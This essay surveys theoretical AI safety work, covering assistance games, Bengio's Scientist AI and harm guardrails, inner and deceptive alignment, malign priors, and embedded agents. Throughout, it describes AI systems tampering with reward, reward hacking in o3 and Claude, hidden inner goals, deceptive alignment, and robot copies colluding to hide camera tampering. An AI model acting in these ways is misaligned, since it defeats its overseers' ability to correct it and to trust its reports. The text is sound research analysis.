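In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth argues that assistance games hide the main open problem by treating the human and the machine as basic parts of the world. A real machine receives keystrokes, sounds and pictures. If its designers decide that whatever arrives through a certain terminal comes from "the human", the mathematics works, but a terminal doesn't want anything. An instruction typed on the cleaning robot's keypad might come from its owner, a child, a burglar or the robot itself. Wyeth asks what the utility function of a terminal in the physical world would be. He thinks much research on assistance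 games misses this question, which Kosoy's proposal tries to address.

A commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement made nearly the opposite criticism. The commenter argued that agents like AIXI treat reward as the thing to maximise, whereas in practice people use it as a signal to get the behaviour they want. The commenter was therefore not surprised that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne found that such agents would tamper with their reward, since the problem these agents solve does not require reward to represent anything. In the commenter's view, the real problem has the form of an assistance game, and researchers should require their agents to solve that instead.

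Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also discussed assistance games, but the commenter found their discussion unconvincing because it combined an extremely powerful learner with very crude signals from the human. The commenter also didn't see why a machine should stop learning what people want once it understands that its observations come through hardware. People know they see each other only through their eyes, and they still learn what their friends want.

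The commenter is right that an agent has misunderstood its reward if it treats the photograph in front of its lens as success. AIXI's formula cannot represent that misunderstanding. But writing down an assistance game doesn't explain how a machine can infer people's wishes from the signals it receives. People do this with the help of shared assumptions about each other, which Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine lacks. Wyeth's objection therefore still stands. He is sceptical of aiming directly at human values and has more confidence in a machine that does little damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals.

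## Can a machine be powerful without pursuing any goal?

An assistance game still gives the machine a goal, even if the machine has to find out what it is. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would rather build a powerful machine that has no goals. It would answer questions about the world, including what people and other machines will do, and would have no preference about the effects of its answers.

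An oracle is a machine that only answers questions. Isolating it doesn't make it safe, because its answers still affect the world through the people who read them. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which the oracle has the goal of escaping and some answer would get it released. In one of the paper's designs, the oracle can choose only from a limited set of answers that people already think are safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes training an oracle, called Scientist AI, that never develops the goal of escaping.

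"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible, few ways to affect the world, and no goals. The paper defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs has no preference between them, but it would have one if its designers gave cats twice the weight.

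Scientist AI has a world model, which proposes causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories, giving the most weight to simple ones that fit the data well. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. Each consistent question has one correct probability, and more computing power brings the system's answer closer to it, whereas it makes a reward maximiser better at finding ways to tamper with its reward.

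### Why its answers should be honest

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this plan into a formal argument. Their predictor Q is a neural network that estimates

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,\,D_n)$$

where y is a statement, x is the context of the question, $P_0$ is a prior that favours simple causal models, and $D_n$ is a fixed set of n records. $P_n$ is the posterior, meaning the prior updated on the records. An honest predictor, in their sense, gives answers that depend on the prior and the data and never on what the answers would bring about. It can still be wrong.

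The argument for accuracy has four components, and the first concerns the data. A language model that learns to continue human text may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues would therefore label every record as either a fact or a claim that someone made. For example, the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards would enter the data as "the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025", which is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements would enter as facts.

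The second component makes the predictor assess whether claims are true. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" as a possible explanation. A second network, the Explainer, generates other explanations, which might include a motive for lying. A single fact can explain thousands of records by different authors, so Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn facts instead of merely imitating what people write.

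Third, the training loss is zero only if Q matches the posterior on every question, so Q should approach the posterior with enough computation. Fourth, confident errors should become rare. For example, the share of questions on which Q is more than 95% sure but the posterior is less than 90% sure should fall to zero.

This last result takes only a few lines to prove, because it assumes that errors of every size become rare. It also concerns the questions people are likely to ask. An agent trying to get a harmful plan approved might instead search for the rare question that the predictor gets wrong. Nobody has yet written the program that labels the data. Like BoMAI's theorems, the argument assumes that a correct model of the world is among those considered.

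### Consequence-invariance

A predictor may have dangerous flaws long before it approaches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, so that it never favours a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out rewarding the predictor for results in the world. It also rules out releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true more often, since that version may have made the world easier to predict.

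Let σ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that changes neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Write σy for the statement that y becomes after the rearrangement. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

$$Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=Q(y\mid x)$$

Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged question. Training is consequence-invariant if, for any two predictors Q and Q′,

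$$\Pr(\sigma Q\to\sigma Q')=\Pr(Q\to Q')$$

where the arrow means that one training step turns the first predictor into the second. The posterior is consequence-invariant, because σ changes neither the prior nor the data. So is a predictor that answers 50% to everything, which means that invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In an example from the paper, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, provided it is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every announcement in that range is accurate. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to +3 could announce 3/4 whenever the marker was below 3 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

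Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor that outputs 3/4 at +1 must output 1/4 at −1. Steering towards +3 requires 3/4 at both positions, so the definition excludes it. However, the definition allows a predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0, because that predictor treats left and right alike. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the requirement is hard to test from a predictor's answers.

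### Are deceptive predictors rare?

The safety argument starts with a harmful event H, which the designers name in ordinary language. A guardrail uses the predictor to check the predictor's own answers, and withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a set amount or more. A predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior, using it would raise the log-odds of H above a second limit even with the guardrail.

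This argument has three components:

1. Serious harm requires many coordinated errors, because the predictor must repeatedly judge dangerous answers to be safe.
2. Among randomly initialised predictors with about the same loss, very few make the right combination of errors.
3. Consequence-invariant training has no signal that would lead it to those few.

The theorem combines the last two. At every step of training,

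$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C\,R$$

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar loss before training, and C is the most by which training multiplies that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R might be tiny. Suppose that severely harming 100 users would require the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

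A geometrical version treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the share of predictors with at least a fraction v of their squared error in the harmful dimensions is at most

$$\exp\left[-\frac d2\left(v\ln\frac{v}{m/d}+(1-v)\ln\frac{1-v}{1-m/d}\right)\right]$$

when v is above the average, m/d. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them harmful, the average is 1%. The share of predictors with 5% or more is below $10^{-8{,}900}$. This is the sense in which dangerous predictors are exponentially rare.

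These figures depend on errors being spread out or independent, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million ignored all harm that builds up slowly, it might make all 10,000 errors at once, and R would then be at least one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. No one can calculate R or C in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a low estimate of R, but failing to find any wouldn't confirm it. The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra to prove, so the case for safety depends on the informal reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

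The theorem is also narrow, covering only hidden goals in a single predictor. It leaves out misuse, honest mistakes, deliberately biased data, interacting predictors and agents built on top of a predictor. Because it measures danger by the posterior, it doesn't cover hazards the data don't reveal, or hypotheses in the prior that would mislead any predictor.

Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. Small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added together, the probability of a disaster could rise from one in a million to about 2%.

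### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose people ask the predictor whether a bank will fail. If it announces a probability below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, which then has a 5% chance of failing. If it announces 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Two announcements are then exactly right:

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
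|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

If training rewarded the predictor for how closely its predictions matched what then happened, announcing 99% would score better, because a bank's fate is easier to predict during a run. The predictor would ruin the bank even though no one had given the predictor a goal beyond accuracy.

Consequence-invariant training removes this reward, but someone still has to choose between the two answers. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor treat its own announcement as an action from outside, and ask it what would happen after each possible announcement. Each of these questions has a single answer. An ordinary program around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a probability q that satisfies

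$$q=Q\bigl(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{announce } q)\bigr)$$

where "do" marks the announcement as an action. If there are several solutions, the scaffold chooses by written rules that people can inspect. A rule that prefers the less harmful answer would select 5%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) likewise locates the choice in the scaffold, not the predictor.

Sometimes no forecast would remain accurate once released. A forecast that a burglary is 80% likely might make the neighbours keep watch, which reduces the chance to 10%, while a forecast of 10% leaves it at 80%. The scaffold can then release the least inconsistent answer or none at all. The 2025 proposal was to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That gives a harmless 5% for the bank, but for the burglary it gives 80%, which stops being true once the neighbours hear it.

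This is a good reply to the worry that the predictor will choose among self-fulfilling prophecies to serve a goal of its own. The scaffold makes the choice instead, and in this example that choice determines whether a bank survives. The scaffold is therefore a small optimiser with a stated objective, though people can read its code.

### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network might develop an inner objective that its training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that such an objective, whatever its origin, could do serious harm only through the coordinated errors that they argue are rare. This answer therefore depends on their estimate of how rare such errors are.

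A related problem is getting a model to report what it knows, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a predictor learns from the cleaning robot's camera. It may learn to recognise when a photograph covers the lens, because this helps it predict the next picture. But if someone asks whether the floor is clean, it might instead report whether the picture will look clean. Both interpretations of the question fit all the data from days when nobody touched the camera.

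Bengio and colleagues expect other evidence to fix the meaning of the question. "The floor is clean" has to fit dust measurements, visitors' complaints and the same claim in other languages, and a predictor that treated the sentence as describing the picture instead of the floor would fit these less well. The Explainer also has to state its reasons in sentences. The predictor gives each sentence a probability that feeds into the final answer, so a false explanation tends to increase the loss.

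They accept that this doesn't reveal knowledge that the network cannot put into words. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system "may withhold knowledge, but it won't lie". That could be enough for a guardrail that blocks actions whenever it is unsure, but not if the predictor is confidently wrong because it has learned the wrong meaning of "clean".

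### Acting on the answers

Suppose a simple program uses an accurate predictor to estimate how much reward each of the robot's plans would earn, then carries out the one with the highest estimate. If the predictor gives 0.80 for cleaning and 0.95 for covering the camera and guarding it, the program covers the camera and guards it. AIXI has this structure: its weighted sum over programs is a predictor without a goal, and the maximisation turns it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in the same way, even by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, acting on the answer, and feeding in the results.

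They propose to use the predictor as a guardrail that blocks any action with too high a probability of harm. But the predictor doesn't know which of its theories of the world is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. If the guardrail follows the majority of theories, it may miss a danger that the true theory predicts. If it always uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory, it will never underestimate the danger as long as one of the theories is true, but it may block nearly every action.

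Their solution, as in Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, is to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. They rank the theories by their current probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call this set $I^\alpha$. If the true theory had an initial probability of w and α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

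$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\in I^\alpha}\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

To prove this, suppose the true theory generates the data. Then the expected value of 1 divided by the theory's probability never rises, so the chance that this probability ever falls below δw is at most δ. As long as the probability stays above δw, it is also above α, so the theory remains in the set.

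Suppose the robot wants to use a strong solvent and three theories remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance that the solvent does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Floor is sealed | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Floor is worn | 0.07 | 2% |
| Floor is untreated wood | 0.03 | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 2%, so a guardrail that blocked anything with an average above 5% would allow the solvent. With α = 0.05, the guardrail drops the last theory and gets a bound of 2%, so it also allows the solvent. With α = 0.02, it keeps all three theories, gets a bound of 60%, and blocks the solvent.

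As with the pessimistic agent, extreme caution is needed if the true theory starts out improbable. If w is one in a billion, a 99% guarantee requires α below $10^{-11}$, and almost any action may then look dangerous. There is a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source, which excludes data that an agent gathers while it learns. After enough independent data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm never underestimates the true risk.

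Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if any single reward is too high. The agent has to work out which of 1,024 reward rules applies. In 10,000 games, guardrails with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, they rarely blocked anything and explosions were common. With α in between, they did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. Since all 1,024 rules start equally likely, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, which makes the guardrail overcautious.

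The bound is more useful against tampering. The theories "harm has occurred" and "someone has recorded harm" fit the evidence equally well until the record fails, as did the theories about the box and the camera in Cohen's thought experiment. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to interfere with the record if the true theory counts that interference as harm.

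The guardrail still needs a description of harm. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and the predictor isn't trying to get around it. But an agent behind the guardrail might try to get around it, because the agent gains from any harmful plan the description misses.

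Scientist AI therefore replaces the powerful optimiser instead of showing how to make one safe. The Legg–Hutter measure applies to policies, and a predictor has no policy until someone adds a rule for choosing actions. Many uses may not need such a rule. In research, for example, the system could suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between theories, and people could carry them out. *AI Safety* (2026) pairs the predictor with an agent. The predictor might forecast the effects of a proposed software patch, while separate checks control what the agent can do. Bengio believes that his honest predictor can also become a capable agent without losing its guarantees, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents, such as a robot that has to clean the floor by itself.

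## Do the guarantees carry over to trained systems?

Developers build modern AI systems by training a neural network until it scores well and then running it, not by programming AIXI's formula or one of its safer variants. A theorem about an ideal agent applies to that network only if the network satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The network may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded, or rely on a misleading hypothesis. Unlike the ideal agent, it is also part of the world it acts on and can only approximate the ideal calculation.

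### Training may produce a different goal

Theorems about reward-maximising agents begin by stipulating what the agent maximises, but nobody can stipulate this for a trained network. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues describe training as a search through the possible settings θ of a network. If training finds a network that is itself an optimiser, with an inner objective of its own, then

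$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbf{E}\left[O_{\text{train}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbf{E}\left[O_{\text{inner}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

Training compares networks only by how their policies score on the training objective, so any inner objective that produces the right behaviour during training does equally well, whatever it would lead to later. For example, if all the doors in a set of training mazes are red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. If the doors are blue in a later maze, only the first agent will still seek them.

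Hubinger and colleagues give three examples that involve cleaning robots:

| Inner objective | Why the robot cleans during training | What it might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping removes the dust | Scatter the dust and sweep it up again |
| Collect dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source | Vacuum the soil out of a potted plant |
| Minimise the amount of stuff in existence | It mistakenly thinks cleaning destroys dirt | Stop cleaning once it learns the truth |

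The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a network represents the training objective internally but pursues it only as a means to some other goal. It would behave as intended as long as doing so served that goal.

Training need not produce an optimiser at all, since a network can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following simple rules. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show why varied tasks might favour one. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of remaining options, and must prepare the network for N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on making the network able to do x bits of searching for itself. Each situation then gets

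$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x² (invented figures), the best choice for four situations is x = 2, which gives 251 bits instead of the 250 available without any searching by the network. For 40 situations it is x = 20, which gives 35 bits instead of 25. So searching becomes more worthwhile as the tasks become more varied.

Limiting the network's computing time might discourage this kind of search, but it might also favour cruder goals, because they are quicker to act on. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than caring about pain directly.

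All this shows only that the problem is possible. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the alignment researcher Abram Demski complains that people try to prevent particular scenarios in which a bad inner objective might arise. He thinks the core problem is that nobody has an argument that rules such objectives out. A rich enough set of networks contains some with harmful goals, and a powerful search returns only networks with very high scores. Some of the harmful networks score very highly, so the search may return one.

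Turning this into mathematics requires defining what the search must not return. Demski suggests several options but admits that he has no single definition. One option is to treat a harmful goal as an ordinary failure to generalise from the training data, which a strong enough guarantee of generalisation would exclude. That guarantee would have to do more than make errors rare, because a network could make its one error at the worst possible moment. Other options are to limit how much computing a network does after training, or to look for an explicit representation of goals inside it. Bengio and colleagues later attempted the missing argument with a bound on dangerous predictors, but it covers only predictors.

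### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Theorems about reward maximisers would apply to capable networks if those networks reliably came to pursue reward. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that they generally won't, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to seek out rubbish. If the robot later discovers the button, it has no particular reason to press it. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would change the robot's habits and leave the rubbish on the floor.

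The usual reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, such as reaching red doors. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly want other things. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but denies that real training leads towards AIXI.

Turner has since withdrawn part of this argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he notes that a language model has already learned the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that values the reward signal itself. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its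 own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. When models cheat by writing the expected answers to tests into a program, Turner thinks they are finding unintended solutions rather than pursuing the reward signal.

One commenter replied that models like OpenAI's o3 do seem to aim to "solve the task", and that the task they pursue is closer to whatever earns reward than to what people meant. A robot with that kind of goal would cover its camera even if the number in its memory were not part of the goal.

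Wyeth defends the opposite view in the discussion of *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. He argues that developers train a network to get reward and almost nothing else, across a huge range of tasks and several changes of setting. A network is dangerous only if it generalises well, and he thinks such a network should also keep pursuing reward in new settings. He asks why a new calendar year would change the network's goal without also ruining its abilities. He also expects future systems to keep learning while they work and to receive many rewards during a single long task, which would make them more like AIXI. Cohen says in the same discussion that he doesn't consider misaligned inner objectives a likely problem for highly advanced agents either.

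Competence may generalise further than goals do, which partly answers Wyeth's question. A robot that misjudges the position of the stairs soon gets evidence of its error, but if it has learned to seek red things instead of doors, nothing corrects it until it meets a door of another colour. Wyeth's argument still gets stronger as training becomes more varied, because each new kind of task rules out some of the alternatives to reward as the system's goal.

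Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader that scores the model rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the model pursues the grader's reward, the two copies should behave differently. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly because models may recognise a test. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

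They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task the model had to choose between finishing a job and keeping a promise to its supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. On average over 14 sets of coding tests, the models also followed the grader's preferences more as training went on, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

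This is good evidence against the idea that training leaves models indifferent to what earns reward. It doesn't refute Turner's narrower prediction, because the models were choosing which behaviour to produce, not seizing the reward signal. Højmark and colleagues also can't tell whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, and their results cover only the tasks they tested.

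If a trained system's inner objective differs from its reward, the safety theorems for BoMAI, the pessimistic agents and Golden Handcuffs don't apply to it, since each derives safe behaviour from the rewards the agent expects. The guarantees for corrigible utility functions and assistance games fail for the same reason. A quantiliser that samples from a real person's actions keeps its guarantee, because the guarantee limits the probability of each action regardless of anyone's goals. A verifier that checks each output of an untrusted network also keeps its guarantee. Wyeth, in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), doubts that a failure to learn reward maximisation should reassure anyone, since a network that learned something stranger but competed equally well would be no safer.

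Designers could avoid part of the problem by training a network only to predict reward and using an ordinary search program to choose actions. The objective would then be explicit, as it is in AIXI. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data still wouldn't determine what the network predicts in unfamiliar situations.

### Hypotheses that predict well in order to mislead

An agent with exactly the right objective could still go wrong because of what it believes. Paul Christiano's argument that this could happen to an agent with the universal prior sounds like science fiction, but each step follows from the definition of the prior:

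1. The prior includes a program for every computable universe, and universes with simple laws get a lot of weight. Some of them are nothing like ours but run long enough for intelligent life to evolve. A program doesn't need extra bits to describe the inhabitants, because they follow from the laws.
2. To predict the cleaning robot's camera, a program has to run a universe and read out data from some place in it. An honest program runs our universe and reads the camera. Another runs a different universe and reads the marks at some conspicuous spot.
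3. The inhabitants might realise that whatever they write at that spot is a prediction for somebody. If they want influence beyond their own universe, they can simulate ours, find an agent whose decisions matter, and write down exactly what it will observe.
4. Their program then predicts as well as the honest one, so the robot's experience never counts against it. It may also be shorter. The honest program needs bits to pick one camera out of all the places and times in our universe. The inhabitants pick their target by its importance, which may take far fewer.
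5. At a moment of their choosing, they write something false, for example that the reward will collapse unless the robot unlocks a certain door.

If the honest program were 1,000 bits long and the misleading one 990, the misleading one would have about 1,000 times the weight, and the robot would unlock the door. Nobody can calculate the real lengths, so the argument shows that this could happen but not how likely it is.

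Demski describes a version that needs no other universe. A program that predicts a world full of people already has to represent goals and planning, so a short piece of extra code that reuses those parts might make it predict accurately until some date and then give deliberately false predictions. If the extra code is 30 bits long, the altered program starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Occam's razor suggests that one of the shortest hypotheses is right, but it doesn't guarantee that the very shortest is. A prior can also predict very well and still be unsafe for planning, because a few errors can be disastrous if an adversary chooses where they occur.

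Penalising slow programs would count against those that simulate a civilisation, but it may not exclude every treacherous program. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't be an optimiser. Hubinger and Kosoy later proposed counterexamples. A table of all the answers grows exponentially with the length of the input, so a very small circuit has no room for one and has to use a cleverer method, which might be a search. Another approach counts a program as one bit longer each time its running time doubles. Demski objects that a person needs only a fixed amount of thought for each new word or action, so a limit on running time that excludes human-like intelligence would exclude nearly everything useful. A treacherous program could also spread a long calculation over months of ordinary work.

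Cohen's reply is to require agreement, as his pessimistic imitator does. A misleading hypothesis then can't cause an action that the true one rules out. Demski grants this, but raises several objections:

- Running 100 hypotheses takes 100 times as much computing.
- If the hypotheses are networks from repeated training runs, they may all share the same flaw.
- The correct hypothesis has to be among those on the list and must never fall off it, even though a false one may make luckier guesses for a while.
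- A misleading hypothesis can still disagree on purpose and so choose when the machine asks for help. A self-driving car might ask in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

Demski considers the last objection decisive. Cohen's theorem limits the total number of requests but not when they come, and no computable formula gives a date after which they stop.

Another commenter thinks Demski has miscategorised the problem. Suppose a machine has to predict what a Dr Nefarious will do, and he wants to influence it. If it predicts correctly, he can manipulate it through its predictions. No improvement in the search for hypotheses would help, because nobody has specified what the machine should do in this situation. In the commenter's view, an objective has no meaning apart from its data and prior, so a prior that lets in manipulators is a badly stated objective. Demski replied that somebody has to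 solve the problem whatever its category. Wyeth makes the related point that AIXI, with a bad enough prior, could go on believing in an absurd source of reward, which would look to an observer just like a wrong inner objective.

Scientist AI is the most vulnerable of the candidates, because its safety theorem doesn't cover hypotheses that corrupt the posterior itself. A quantiliser's limit on hidden harm still holds, even if the machine's scores are nonsense. The safety theorem for Golden Handcuffs also holds, because its alarms apply even to misleading worlds, so no hypothesis can make a sufficiently new action look attractive. But a misleading hypothesis could still make a harmful, familiar action look attractive, or make the outlook seem bad enough that the agent hands over control at a bad moment.

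### Agents that are part of their world

AIXI is defined as separate from the world it acts on, so it plans as though the same formula will choose all its later actions. It can learn that its wheels stop responding after a crash, because that is a fact about the environment, but it can't represent a change in how it chooses actions. A robot that planned this way might swap its processor for a cheaper one and expect to go on planning perfectly.

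Copies cause a different problem. Suppose an agent and its exact copy each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats its copy as part of the environment assigns the same probability p to the copy cooperating, whatever it chooses itself. Defecting is then worth 1 + 4p and cooperating 3p, so the agent defects. The copy reasons identically, and both get 1. If the agent and its copy each realised that they were bound to choose alike, both would cooperate and get 3.

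AIXI can't exactly model a world that contains another AIXI either, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI isn't.

Meulemans and colleagues address the last two problems with an agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. It predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its own choice becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. To include such agents among the hypotheses, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the device. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false. They prove that the agent's hypotheses then include the true universe, and that a group of these agents comes arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in which each does as well as possible according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how alike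 they are. A preference for simple hypotheses favours the belief that agents are alike, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

These are advances in prediction and cooperation, not safety, and cooperation between machines may not be what their owners want. If the owners used a copy of the cleaning robot to report tampering with the camera, both robots might do better if the copy didn't report it. An agent that can predict its own behaviour may also still have an incentive to cover the lens. AIXI Labs' list of open problems still includes how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

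Wyeth suspects that embedding matters less than is often assumed, at least while progress is fairly gradual. In practice, self-improvement looks more like AI speeding up ordinary software engineering than like the case theorists once worried about, in which a machine rewrites its own code and needs a proof that the new version is trustworthy. That seems a fair description of how developers work now, but it doesn't address the case of a robot that can reach its own off switch.

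The guarantees most at risk require the true environment to be on the agent's list, because a world that contains the agent usually isn't on it. These include the competence theorems for BoMAI and Golden Handcuffs and the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent of 2020. Designs for shutdown buttons are also vulnerable if the machine can edit the program that responds to the button. Golden Handcuffs has some protection, because its condition on the size of the imagined penalty doesn't require a correct model of the world, and "the agent changes its own handover rule" may be a simple new event. But the theorem covers that event only if it appears in the agent's record while the agent's hardware still runs the original rule.

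### How close is close enough?

The last difference is that the universal prior may describe neural networks only roughly. AIXI favours hypotheses with short programs, and networks seem to have a similar bias. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that networks tend to fit a simple function to their training data even when nobody penalises complexity. Developers often add such penalties, and a network of limited size has to compress what it learns. This is some reason to think that theorems about the universal prior are relevant to networks. But the evidence is old, and it shows only a tendency, not that a network halves the probability it gives a hypothesis for each extra bit of program length. AIXI Labs lists the effect of limited computing and model size on this bias as an open question.

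Small differences in what counts as simple can matter a lot. If "the lens is covered" takes 20 more bits to express in a network's own concepts than in the reference machine's language, the penalty in Golden Handcuffs has to be about a million times larger to guard against that event.

AIXI Labs believes that agents trained for long tasks converge to some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but says that this claim needs to be more rigorous. The commenter who preferred assistance games found it plausible that theorists can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think that popular training methods produce one. Developers mostly use short episodes with fairly secure rewards, and keep doing so because it gets them the behaviour they want.

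Wyeth's own case for using AIXI is more modest. He compares approaches to safety by how much access each assumes people will have to the inside of a machine:

| Approach | What it assumes people can see or control | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams | The agent's incentives, set from outside | People may wrongly assume that the agent sees the world as the diagram does |
| Assistance games | A channel that belongs to the human | They hide the problem of defining the human |
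| Debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge | The rules of the contest | It doesn't address goals that generalise badly |
| Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn | Fine details of the network as it learns | It may be too detailed, and nobody knows which result to select |
| Natural latents, a search for the concepts a model uses | Very little at first, and more if the search succeeds | It will be hard to make progress |
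| AIXI | A predictor that people can query, and an explicit goal | Reinforcement learning doesn't produce a network with a visible planner |

He thinks the assumptions behind AIXI are about right for language models before reinforcement learning, which are close to black boxes that give probabilities. For systems trained with rewards, he treats the assumptions as a list of things engineers should try to provide, such as a separate predictor, or a detector that could make an agent pessimistic in unfamiliar situations.

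He also concedes that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, if at all. Any guarantees that carry over must therefore tolerate errors by a constant factor, and such errors "would probably be enough to mess up value alignment". This is why he thinks more about controlling machines than about giving them human values. A rule that hands over control in new situations may still work if the imagined penalty is ten times larger than necessary, but a machine that has to weigh its owner's wishes correctly has no such margin. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a slight change in the weights turned a machine that serves its owner into one that works against her.

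Wyeth gives a further reason in "The hard core of alignment". What people want is too complicated to write down, so a machine has to learn it by acting and getting feedback. But a machine competent enough to learn this way may already be able to interfere with the feedback. So a crude safeguard that works before the machine can interfere may be more useful than a precise one that is ready only afterwards.

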